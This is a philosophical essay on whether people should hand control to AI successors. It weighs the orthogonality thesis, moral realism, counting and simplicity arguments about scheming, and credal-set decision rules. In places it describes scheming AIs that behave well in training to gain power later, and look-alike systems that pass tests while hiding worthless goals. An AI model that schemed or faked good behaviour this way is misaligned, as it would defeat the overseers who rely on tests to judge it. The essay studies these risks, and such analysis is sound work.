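The moral realist's objection to Bostrom applies whatever goes into an AI's training. A superintelligence would be much better than people at discovering truths, including ones that nobody can observe, such as those of mathematics. Realists expect it to discover moral truths in the same way, for instance that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake, and to act on them if it is fully rational.

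A realist can add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip-maker proves little. People can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but they would expect a good general reasoner to accept it. Clever psychopaths are a harder case for the realist because they are real people. The realist replies that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that humans often fail to do what they know they should, whereas a perfectly rational agent would not.

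Another objection is that reasoning might only make an agent's beliefs more consistent. Many moral outlooks are consistent, and there is no obvious way to tell which is true. An agent that started out valuing paperclips might develop a coherent ethics based on paperclips and keep it. Realists reply that reasoning can also reveal truths that weren't implicit in a person's existing beliefs. If they are right about this and about motivation, a sufficiently rational agent can't have worthless goals. But hardly anyone can be certain of every premise, so someone persuaded by the argument should conclude only that worthless goals are less probable.

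### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, put the pressure on the word "intelligence" instead. They reconstruct the usual argument for AI risk from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The usual conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, or more of what humans have in virtually every domain, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

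Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, an agent could reflect on its goals, as humans do. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could come to doubt that this was a sensible way to live, so the second premise would need much more support. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. Go programs already outplay every human but threaten nobody, because they calculate only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could step back this far would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

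The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone would have negative utility, but if it values only winning, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and it would judge the claim false. Greater intelligence might make the program less likely to accept moral claims, for the same reason that it makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese.

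A paperclip-maker that reflected on its goal would almost always keep it, just as it would refuse a pill to make it kind, because either change would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees and destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses, so the paperclip-maker agrees because that leaves more paperclips.

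Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The reply also works better for an agent with one goal than for an agent with many. Humans often revise a goal by judging it against their other goals, and a trained network with a mixture of wants might do the same. The result would depend on the mixture. An AI that had inherited a good deal of human concern might reason its way to better values, but the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, with its 200 strange wants, might only make those wants more consistent.

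Even if Müller and Cannon are right, they have shown only that one argument for the danger fails. They do not try to show that worthless goals are impossible or improbable, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. Someone who includes every prior that nobody has ruled out would still have to include a low g.

### How much moral realism would have to deliver

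Häggström also argues that a superintelligence would abandon paperclips on moral grounds only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without eliminating it.

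A little arithmetic shows what this does to g. Let t be the probability that the tall order is true, and g₀ the probability that the successor has worthwhile goals if it is false. If objectively right goals count as worthwhile, then

g = t + (1 − t) × g₀

Suppose g₀ is 0.37, the worst case in the earlier example. If someone gives each of the three claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, then t is about 0.51 and g is about 0.69, which is enough to justify handing over even if training is haphazard. With 50 per cent for each claim, t is 0.125 and g is only about 0.45.

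To exclude every pessimistic prior this way, a supporter would have to rule out any t below about 0.365. Philosophers disagree about all three claims, and it is hard to see what would justify so high a minimum. If a person is sure that t is at least, say, 0.1, that alone raises the worst-case value of handing over slightly, from 37 to 43.

Objectively right goals might also be bad for the person deciding. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that acted on it might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. A person who sees little value in a universe of pure pleasure could not count it as worthwhile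 merely because it was right under a moral theory.

### Handing over to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their priorities when they find good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Human societies have often made terrible moral errors, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that ours is the first to avoid them. They also doubt that it would be enough for AIs to advise humans who keep the final say. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it, and an amateur who could veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play.

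Bentham's Bulldog expects a good handover to lead to the best possible world if there are moral truths, and to a world that reflects a compromise among reasonable moral views if there aren't. They expect an unguided world if there is no handover. They guess that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth as much as the best world, and the unguided world less than a tenth as much as the compromise world.

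These guesses affect the handover differently from the other arguments. They imply that if a good successor is worth 100, keeping control is worth less than 10, even if there are no moral truths. With worthless successors still at 0, the threshold value of g for handing over is then at most 0.1. A prior with g at 0.3 would no longer be pessimistic, though it would be just as credible as before. But Bentham's Bulldog also says that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad. If that outcome is worth −50 and keeping control is worth 10, the threshold goes back up to 60/150, or 0.4.

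The essay recommends handing over only to AIs that meet several conditions. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved or from methods that reveal their motives directly. The AIs should be good at philosophy and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. Their preferences should be coherent, but they should not lock in whatever they value at the time. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current AIs lack coherent preferences. The AIs should also have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. If the handover happens early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process that lets humans take back control.

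With these conditions, the conclusion is that worthless goals are avoidable if people build carefully. This conclusion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since someone has to give the AIs their interest in moral truth. It does not change the credal set for a handover today, but it adds the option of waiting and handing over only to a system that passes the tests.

The value of that option depends on how often a system with worthless goals would pass. Suppose that g is 0.37 before testing and that every system with worthwhile goals passes. If a fifth of the systems with worthless goals also pass, g rises to about 0.75 for a system that has passed, and handing over to it beats keeping control at 60. If half of them pass, g is only 0.54. Under the look-alike hypothesis, all of them would pass tests of behaviour and g would stay at 0.37, so this proposal depends heavily on the methods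 that reveal motives directly.

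## Whether possible goals deserve probability

Both sides can accept that a highly intelligent AI devoted to making paperclips could exist. They disagree about whether the enormous range of possible goals is a reason to expect a worthless one. Under maxmin, that range matters only if it justifies a pessimistic prior.

### Three readings of orthogonality

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that people make in the name of orthogonality:

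1. Theoretical possibility: neither logic nor physics rules out combining high intelligence with almost any goal.
2. A substantial chance: advanced AI might well turn out to be hostile, so people should be cautious until they have good evidence that it won't.
3. Independence: intelligence and goals have almost no statistical relationship, so learning how intelligent an agent is tells you next to nothing about what it wants.

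According to the essay, some writers retreat to the first claim when someone challenges a bolder one, then go back to the bolder one.

The founding papers argue only for the first claim, but both use looser language. Bostrom mentions the "independence of intelligence and final goals", and Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which a reader could take to mean that a clever agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. The name adds to the confusion, since many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are tiny, but they suggest that even people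 who know the term disagree about what it means.

The size of the space of minds is good evidence for the first claim. Arbital gives the example of a space of minds a million bits wide, which would contain 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. A claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. But this argument supports the possibility of a mind devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to paperclips, and it doesn't show which of them people are likely to build.

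Even independence would not make worthless goals likely. It means only that

P(worthless goal | superintelligent) = P(worthless goal)

If 5 per cent of all the AIs that people build had worthless goals, and goals were independent of intelligence, then 5 per cent of superintelligent AIs would have worthless goals too. An alarming conclusion requires the further premise that worthless goals are common among AIs in general.

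The independence claim may also be false. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that modelling social behaviour well might require some real sense of social responsibility. Or AIs that humans can live with might be about as easy to build as any others, in which case most AIs would be like that because most developers want them to be. The essay takes no position on how likely these possibilities are, and offers them to show that the question is open.

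### Counting the goals that survive training

The usual reason for thinking that worthless goals are common is a counting argument. In its simplest form, very few of the goals an AI could have would lead to a good future, so an AI will probably end up with one of the others. But developers do not pick goals at random, just as manufacturers do not arrange car parts at random. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can build a car, because almost every arrangement of the parts is not a car.

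A better version of the counting argument counts only the goals that would survive training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training will produce schemers, which are AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that is not scheming has to want the coins, the reward itself, or something very closely linked to them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and would collect coins for now because doing so helps it survive and gain power. Many more goals are compatible with scheming than with not scheming, so on this argument training will probably produce a schemer.

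It is not obvious what "more" means here. An AI might want to make exactly n paperclips, for any whole number n, or to help exactly n people. Both lists are infinite, so counting cannot show that either is longer. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the space of goals seems to need a measure instead of a count. A measure, μ, gives a weight to each goal or group of goals. If T is the set of goals that would survive training and W is the set of worthless goals within it, then

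P(worthless goal) = μ(W) / μ(T)

Counting the goals on a finite list is a special case of weighting them, in which every goal gets the same weight. A computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so the possible networks could in theory be counted too. Turning that count into probabilities would still require a reason to think training is equally likely to produce each network.

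Carlsmith does not think anyone has explained how to get from a count of possible goals to a probability. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob chose a restaurant at random, he probably ate Chinese food. If he chose a cuisine first, the number of restaurants matters much less, and someone who knows nothing about his tastes might do better to divide the probability between cuisines.

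Large ratios can also be easier to overcome than they look. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then overcome the ratio, and Carlsmith thinks training a very large model might take more than a million. This shows that training could find a rare goal if something in the process favoured it, but not that anything would.

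He therefore rejects what he calls the strict counting argument, which turns counts directly into probabilities. He gives some weight to a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that influences his own view.

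### Random chords and regrouped goals

The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. Its best-known difficulty is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a randomly drawn chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

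One way to choose a chord is to pick its two ends at random. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end, the three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Another way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre, which has probability 1/2.

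A third way to choose a random chord is to pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is long enough if the point falls inside a smaller circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over its own possibilities, and the words "at random" don't favour any one method. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

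The same thing happens with goals. Suppose only six goals would survive training. Four are worthless: making paperclips, making staples, making titanium cubes and calculating digits of pi. The other two, helping people live well and helping animals live well, are worthwhile. The table applies the principle of indifference to the entries on each of five lists of these goals. It uses the earlier values, so handing over is worth 100g, which has to exceed 60.

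| How the list divides the goals | Entries | Worthless entries | g | Value of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal separately | 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 33 |
| By subject: objects, numbers, people, animals | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 50 |
| By who benefits: people, animals, nobody | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Separately, with ten colours of paperclip | 15 | 13 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Separately, with eight ideas of a good human life | 13 | 4 | 0.69 | 69 |

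The AI and its training are the same in every row, but the third and fifth lists favour handing over and the others favour keeping control. The last two rows show that using the most detailed list available does not help, because adding detail to the worthless goals lowers g and adding detail to the worthwhile ones raises it.

Defenders of the principle of indifference point out that it works well for coins and dice. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that people manufacture dice to land on each side equally often. Nobody has designed neural network training to produce each possible goal equally often.

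### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope also try to show that counting gives the wrong answer about overfitting, where researchers already know the right one. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To generalise, a network has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything on examples it has not seen. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so the counting argument implies that networks should nearly always overfit.

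Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained the network on 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every other problem wrong. The share that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet networks trained this way do generalise to new problems.

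Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, and that ordinary training avoids them. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of the bad networks had settings close to those of the good one.

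Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, replied that this parallel depends on counting functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, when we should count the ways a network or program could implement each one. Carlsmith draws heavily on Hubinger's work on deceptive AI. A straight line is a single function, but a vast number of programs draw it, because the space left over by the shortest program can be filled with any junk.

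For example, suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A rule for the line takes up 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the memory implement it. Storing every training point separately takes up 600 bits and leaves 400 free, so all the programs that memorise the points, whatever they do elsewhere, have 2⁴⁰⁰ settings in total. The line therefore has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings. Counting settings this way predicts that networks generalise, so evidence that they do not overfit does not refute it.

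Hubinger's reply saves the idea of counting, but the pessimist must then estimate how many settings of a real network lead to each kind of goal. That calculation is much harder, and nobody understands networks well enough to do it. Hubinger accepts that he has no conclusive proof that deception is likely.

Carlsmith replies by extending the example of Bob. Suppose the town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob spent his free afternoon playing golf. Counting the options gave the wrong prediction about his afternoon, but it's not clear that this justifies confidence that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. That would require knowing what he liked about golf and whether Mexican food had it too. Similarly, training must select for some quality of networks that generalise, and the optimist has to show that AIs with good goals share it. Carlsmith thinks evidence of that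 kind would be far more valuable than a verdict on the principle of indifference.

Belrose and Pope offer some positive evidence against scheming. They argue, for instance, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices that it could escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Such a low figure has to rest on this evidence, which they present only briefly, because refuting an argument for scheming removes support for it without showing that its probability is tiny.

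### From scheming to worthless goals

This dispute is about scheming, and a schemer's goal need not be worthless. One of Carlsmith's example schemers wants happiness for the rest of time, which some people would consider a good use of the future. An AI can also have a worthless goal without scheming. For example, the agent in CoinRun ran to the right without planning to deceive anyone.

Let s be the probability that a successor is a schemer, a the probability that a schemer's goal is worthless, and b the probability that a non-schemer's goal is worthless. Then

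P(worthless goal) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the probability of scheming is 0.1 per cent, as Belrose and Pope suggest, but an AI that doesn't scheme has a 45 per cent chance of having a worthless goal, the overall probability of a worthless goal is still about 45 per cent. Handing over is then worth about 55 out of 100, and maxmin would reject it. If the probability of scheming is 50 per cent, and the chance of a worthless goal is 60 per cent with scheming and 10 per cent without, the overall probability is 35 per cent and handing over is worth 65. Someone who expects a lot of scheming can therefore rate the handover more highly than someone who expects almost none.

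If the number of overfitted functions does not make overfitting likely, the number of worthless goals does not make worthless goals likely either. But the success of networks at generalising is less reassuring when applied to an AI's goals. Networks generalise to new addition problems that are much like the old ones, while an AI that controls the future would be in a situation unlike any in its training. Belrose and Pope themselves list how AIs behave in unfamiliar situations among the major open questions.

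A pessimist might try to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, equal probabilities for goals might be legitimate even though equal probabilities for behaviours are not. This would separate the argument about goals from the failed prediction about overfitting.

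Belrose and Pope answer that a network's habits explain its goals. They hold that a network learns many habits, each suited to some context, and that saying it has a goal summarises those habits. If so, goals are not fundamental, and Huemer's restriction excludes them. Even if they are right, the look-alike hypothesis survives, because it can be restated without goals, as the claim that the system behaves well in present tests but would fill the future with something worthless once it was in charge. Their view changes how people should investigate that possibility, but does not rule it out. Huemer's rule would not help a pessimist much anyway, because the six goals in the table still have no single correct grouping.

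### Simplicity as a measure

The chord puzzle would have an answer if people knew how the chord was drawn, and a measure over goals would be less arbitrary if it reflected how training works. Simplicity is the most popular basis for such a measure. Real patterns tend to be simple, and a bias towards simple functions might explain why networks generalise well.

Bostrom remarks that an AI that only counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, which is a reason to think simplicity favours worthless goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this goes well beyond the claim that such agents are possible, because it implies that some goals are more likely than others. The remark is most convincing if a programmer has to write the goal out, because a definition of pi fits on one line, while nobody has managed to write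 down what makes a human life go well.

To turn this into a measure, suppose each goal has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of bits needed to describe it. If pi takes 20 bits and human flourishing takes 40, pi is about a million (2²⁰) times as probable. But the lengths depend on the language. If another language has a 10-bit word for flourishing and still needs 20 bits for pi, flourishing is about a thousand times as probable as pi. Theorists often set this problem aside because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, doubts that they can always ignore that number, and in this example the 30-bit difference for flourishing is enough to change which goal is more probable.

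Language models may be closer to the second case, since they learn a concept of human flourishing whatever goals they end up with. Carlsmith tries to estimate how much space a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) uses 1 per cent of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total.

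Even this probably exaggerates the saving, because the model would store the concept anyway. Training might only have to add a pointer to the concept to make it a goal. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or a twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that any advantage from simpler goals may be very small.

His conclusion depends on why training favors simple goals. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. If training instead follows the 2⁻ᴸ rule, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as probable. The dispute over what networks favor is not settled.

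Carlsmith mentions one reason to doubt the overwhelming version. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce AIs with that goal even if their training had been entirely about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe, and most stories about misaligned AI involve goals with some connection to training. Goals that come up often in training may become simpler for the network to adopt. But the developers' intended goal comes up often too, so this would also support the optimist's case.

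### What is left without indifference

Some pessimists think the choice of measure hardly matters. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter argues that on every reasonable measure, most goals that do well in training are ones people would not want. Another replies that this seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning would imply that image classifiers and helpful chatbots could not work. The second commenter also gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

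Without the principle of indifference, we can't justify setting g at 0.01 on the grounds that only one possible goal in a hundred is worthwhile, or at 0.5 on the grounds that a goal is either worthwhile or not. Rejecting the principle removes the main support for confidently predicting worthless goals, but it does not provide a more optimistic prior.

This is a standard reason for using a credal set. Someone with a single prior has to choose whether a random chord's chance of being long is 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, and any choice looks arbitrary, but a credal set can include all three. Similarly, someone who cannot choose between the groupings in the table could let g range from 0.13 to 0.69. Handing over would then be worth 13 in the worst case, so maxmin would favour keeping control.

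But there is no obvious reason for the set to stop at 0.13. With n colours of paperclip instead of ten, g is 2/(n + 5), so a thousand colours bring it down to 0.002. If every way of grouping goals supplied an admissible prior, adding colours could bring g arbitrarily close to 0, and maxmin would reject any handover in which a worthless successor was worse than keeping control.

The overfitting parallel is some reason to exclude such priors. A prior whose g is low only because it counts a long list of paperclip colours relies on the same reasoning that led to the wrong prediction that networks could not learn to add. The earlier worst case of 0.37 doesn't depend on that reasoning, because neither of the estimates behind it has to come from counting. A supporter of the handover could therefore be right about counting and still face a worst case of 37.

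## What puts a prior in the set and what removes it

The worst case of 37 matters only if a prior with g at 0.37 belongs in the credal set. The case for pessimistic priors used a generous standard, under which a prior is admissible if nobody has adequate grounds to rule it out. Other writers on credal sets use different standards, some of which admit far more priors than others. Evidence can later change the set by moving the priors in it or by giving people a reason to drop some.

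### Reading priors off a person's choices

Siniscalchi infers a person's set of priors from their behaviour. He calls a prior "plausible" if, within some group of bets, the person chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with that prior would, and no other prior explains those choices equally well.

His example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Suppose a person uses maxmin and allows the probability of green to be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. They judge any bet that pays more on green than on blue as if the probability of green were 1/6, and any bet that pays more on blue as if the probability of blue were 1/6. The priors they use for these two kinds of bet are their only plausible priors. A gambler who loves unclear odds and judges every bet by its best case has the same two.

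Someone who uses maxmin with g from 0.3 to 0.95 would judge a handover as if g were 0.3, and an insurance policy that pays out if the successor's goals are worthless as if g were 0.95. Both priors are therefore plausible in Siniscalchi's sense. By this standard, a pessimistic prior is admissible for a person if and only if their choices are cautious enough.

This standard can describe a person's credal set, but it can't determine what the set should be. People deciding whether to hand over want the set to guide their choice, which it can't do if they have to choose first to find out what is in it. The standard also allows a person to value the handover at either 30 or 90, as long as they choose consistently.

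Nehring (2009) argues more generally, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, that a theorem representing someone's preferences with a set of priors compactly redescribes their behaviour, and that we cannot formally infer what lies behind the behaviour from the behaviour alone. A person who avoids the ambiguous urn may hold many priors, or may just handle probabilities badly. Likewise, someone might refuse a handover to AIs out of loyalty to humanity, without any particular view about what the AIs would want.

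### Priors that the evidence leaves open

The philosopher James Joyce instead bases the set on the evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce's view that a person's beliefs should include "all credence functions that the evidence does not exclude". (A credence function, like a prior, assigns a probability to each claim.) This doesn't specify what it takes for evidence to exclude a credence function.

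Roger White, a critic of credal sets, proposed a strict answer, which Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses at length. White's principle lets a person hold a precise probability only if they know the objective chance. Otherwise, their range must cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Nobody knows the objective chance that a successor would have worthless goals, or even whether such a chance exists, so g would have to range from 0 to 1.

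Joyce thinks this is too strict. He imagines an urn of biased coins in which every coin that favours heads has a partner that favours tails to the same degree. A coin drawn from this urn could have any bias, but the probability that it lands heads should be exactly one half, because the biases cancel out. Vallinder gives the example of his friend Jakob, who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that Jakob will eat phaal tonight seems clearly too low and 0.9 clearly too high, even though nobody has worked out the chance.

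Most of the evidence about AI goals is loose in this way. A supporter of the handover can say that a g of 0.001 is unreasonable, just as a probability of 0.001 for the curry is, but it is much harder to say this about a g of 0.5.

Vallinder also shows that if people keep every prior that the evidence does not strictly exclude, their range of probabilities can fail to narrow however much evidence they get. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that it is close to fair. But one possible prior treats the coin as if it had already landed heads 13,000 times and tails 1,000 times. Under that prior, the probability of heads starts at 13,000/14,000, or about 0.93, and only falls to 13,500/15,000, or 0.9, after the thousand real tosses. However many more tosses there are, some prior will still give heads a probability of 0.9, and another will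 give it 0.1.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce accepts it for the coin, because someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how tosses should change their mind. Vallinder replies that people who followed the standard consistently would stay maximally uncertain about nearly everything, because they would be maximally uncertain about any claim that their evidence did not logically prove or refute. He considers this a decisive reason to reject the standard.

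Joyce mentions a possible repair but does not endorse it. It requires each prior to start within limits such as 0.05 and 0.95 and to give some probability to every range of biases. Vallinder proves that this fails, and the stubborn prior above meets both conditions. Limiting stubbornness directly would work better. If no prior could count for more than 100 imaginary tosses, the thousand real ones would narrow the range to between about 0.45 and 0.55. But the limit of 100 does not follow from the evidence, so whoever sets it is adding their own judgement.

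Vallinder suggests that people may have to accept this. They could require every prior in the set to be compatible with the evidence, but allow the set to leave out some compatible priors. Bradley (2022) is less worried, and argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia does not affect a large class of credal sets.

Under the sixth premise of the case for pessimism, a prior is admissible if nobody has adequate grounds to rule it out. If only strict refutation counted as adequate, a g close to 0 would stay in the set whatever researchers discovered, and maxmin would reject the handover before any research began. The premise is reasonable only if adequate grounds include judgements like the one about Jakob's dinner. Anyone defending the low priors then has to argue for them on their merits, because it isn't enough that nobody has disproved them.

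### Logical and serious possibility

Levi also keeps every distribution that a person has not ruled out, but these distributions cover only hypotheses that are consistent with what the person is already certain of. In his other work he calls such a hypothesis a serious possibility. For example, it is logically possible that the laws of physics will change tomorrow and stop every computer, but someone who is certain that they will not change can ignore this when deciding whether to buy a laptop.

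A successor that wants only paperclips is a serious possibility for most people, because nothing they are certain of rules it out. Only someone certain of all three claims in Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" could rule it out, and few people are.

But a serious possibility can still be very improbable. Levi separates the list of hypotheses from the permissible distributions over it, so a person could put worthless goals on the list and permit only distributions that give them less than a 5 per cent chance. So showing that a worthless successor is seriously possible does not make any pessimistic prior admissible.

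Nehring's version of Pascal's wager shows a problem with admitting priors merely because they are logically possible. Blaise must choose between a secular life and one of many faiths, each with a jealous god. If a god exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one is worth −11 and a secular life is worth −10. If there is no god, a religious life is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Blaise is completely ignorant, so he admits every logically well-defined prior, including, for each god, one that gives that god's existence probability 1.

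With such a set, maxmin compares only the worst outcomes. A secular life is worth −10 at worst and every faith −11, so Blaise stays secular. If a wrong faith were worth −9 instead, he would become religious. Evidence about the gods would make no difference unless it ruled out one of the outcomes. Applied to the handover, the same standard means comparing 0 with 60 and keeping control, however well successors seem likely to turn out. Nehring also gives a version with one god, in which Blaise considers probabilities up to about 10 per cent reasonable. That range is based on a view of the evidence, so better evidence could change it.

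A supporter of the handover therefore has to show that low values of g are unreasonable. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* gives some idea of how hard this is. It responds to Cappelen and colleagues, who challenged the hope that extremely powerful AIs would have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, and concludes that their arguments would not rationally require people to become much less confident in this hope.

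Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AIs will work for some people against others and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that the same is true of nation states, and that without a concrete account of how the conflict leads to destruction, few people would call it unreasonable to expect humanity to survive nation states. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a paper by Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralisation. Svarc points out that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem, and warn that the examples give little information about how often it happens in practice.

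If Svarc is right, optimistic priors stay in the set. Under maxmin this does not help a supporter of the handover, who needs an argument against the pessimistic priors as strong as the one Svarc demands against the optimistic ones. Svarc does not offer such an argument and makes no specific claims about what future AIs will want.

### Mixing one prior with anything at all

Many people would like a set that takes worthless goals seriously without including every conceivable prior. Statisticians often build one by contamination. A person starts with a reference prior P₀, which represents their best guess, and mixes it with another prior Q, which can be anything at all:

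P = (1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × Q

The set contains one mixture for every possible Q. The weight ε, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the person distrusts their best guess.

Suppose the reference prior has a g of 0.9. The most pessimistic Q is certain of worthless goals and contributes nothing to g, so the lowest g in the set is 0.9(1 − ε). If ε is 0.2, the lowest g is 0.72, and handing over is worth at least 72, which is more than the 60 from keeping control. If ε is 0.4, the lowest g is 0.54, and handing over is worth 54 at worst, so maxmin favors keeping control. The two options are equal when 0.9(1 − ε) is 0.6, which gives an ε of one third.

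The most pessimistic possible opinion is a component of the mixtures, but it is not itself a member of the set unless ε is 1. Giving some weight to worthless goals therefore does not settle whether a prior on them is admissible.

The tipping point depends on the reference prior and the values assigned to the outcomes. If the reference g is 0.7 instead of 0.9, an ε of about 0.14 is enough to tip the decision toward keeping control. If a worthless successor is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold for g rises to about 0.73. With a reference g of 0.9, the tipping point then falls to about 0.19. For a person who rates the human future at 90, the threshold is 0.9, so any contamination is enough to tip the decision toward keeping control.

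The method does not fix ε, so someone who turned to a credal set because they could not defend a single value of g has to defend both a reference value and ε. This is still an improvement on arguing about every possible prior, because the two sides can at least debate whether a person should put more than two thirds of the weight on their best guess.

### What good behaviour can teach

When evidence arrives, the usual method is to update each prior in the set separately with Bayes' theorem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's picture of a committee, each member revises their own opinion, and any member who gave the evidence a probability of zero drops out. For g, the theorem is

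new g = g × P(evidence | worthwhile goals) / P(evidence)

If g is 0, the right-hand side is always 0, so no evidence can change a prior with g = 0. As long as such a prior stays in the set, handing over is worth 0 in the worst case.

Banning exact zeros only partly helps. If g starts at one in a billion and the evidence favours worthwhile goals by a million to one, g rises to only about one in a thousand. If the set contains every g above 0, then for any finite amount of evidence, some g in it is low enough to stay near 0. Contamination avoids this because every mixture keeps a fixed share of the reference prior.

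Less extreme priors do learn from tests, but only up to a point. Suppose developers put an AI in a situation where it could behave well or badly, and it behaves well. One prior in the set divides the possibilities like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of good behaviour | Probability after one good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile goals | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Worthless goals that show in tests | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
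| Look-alike: worthless goals that do not show | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

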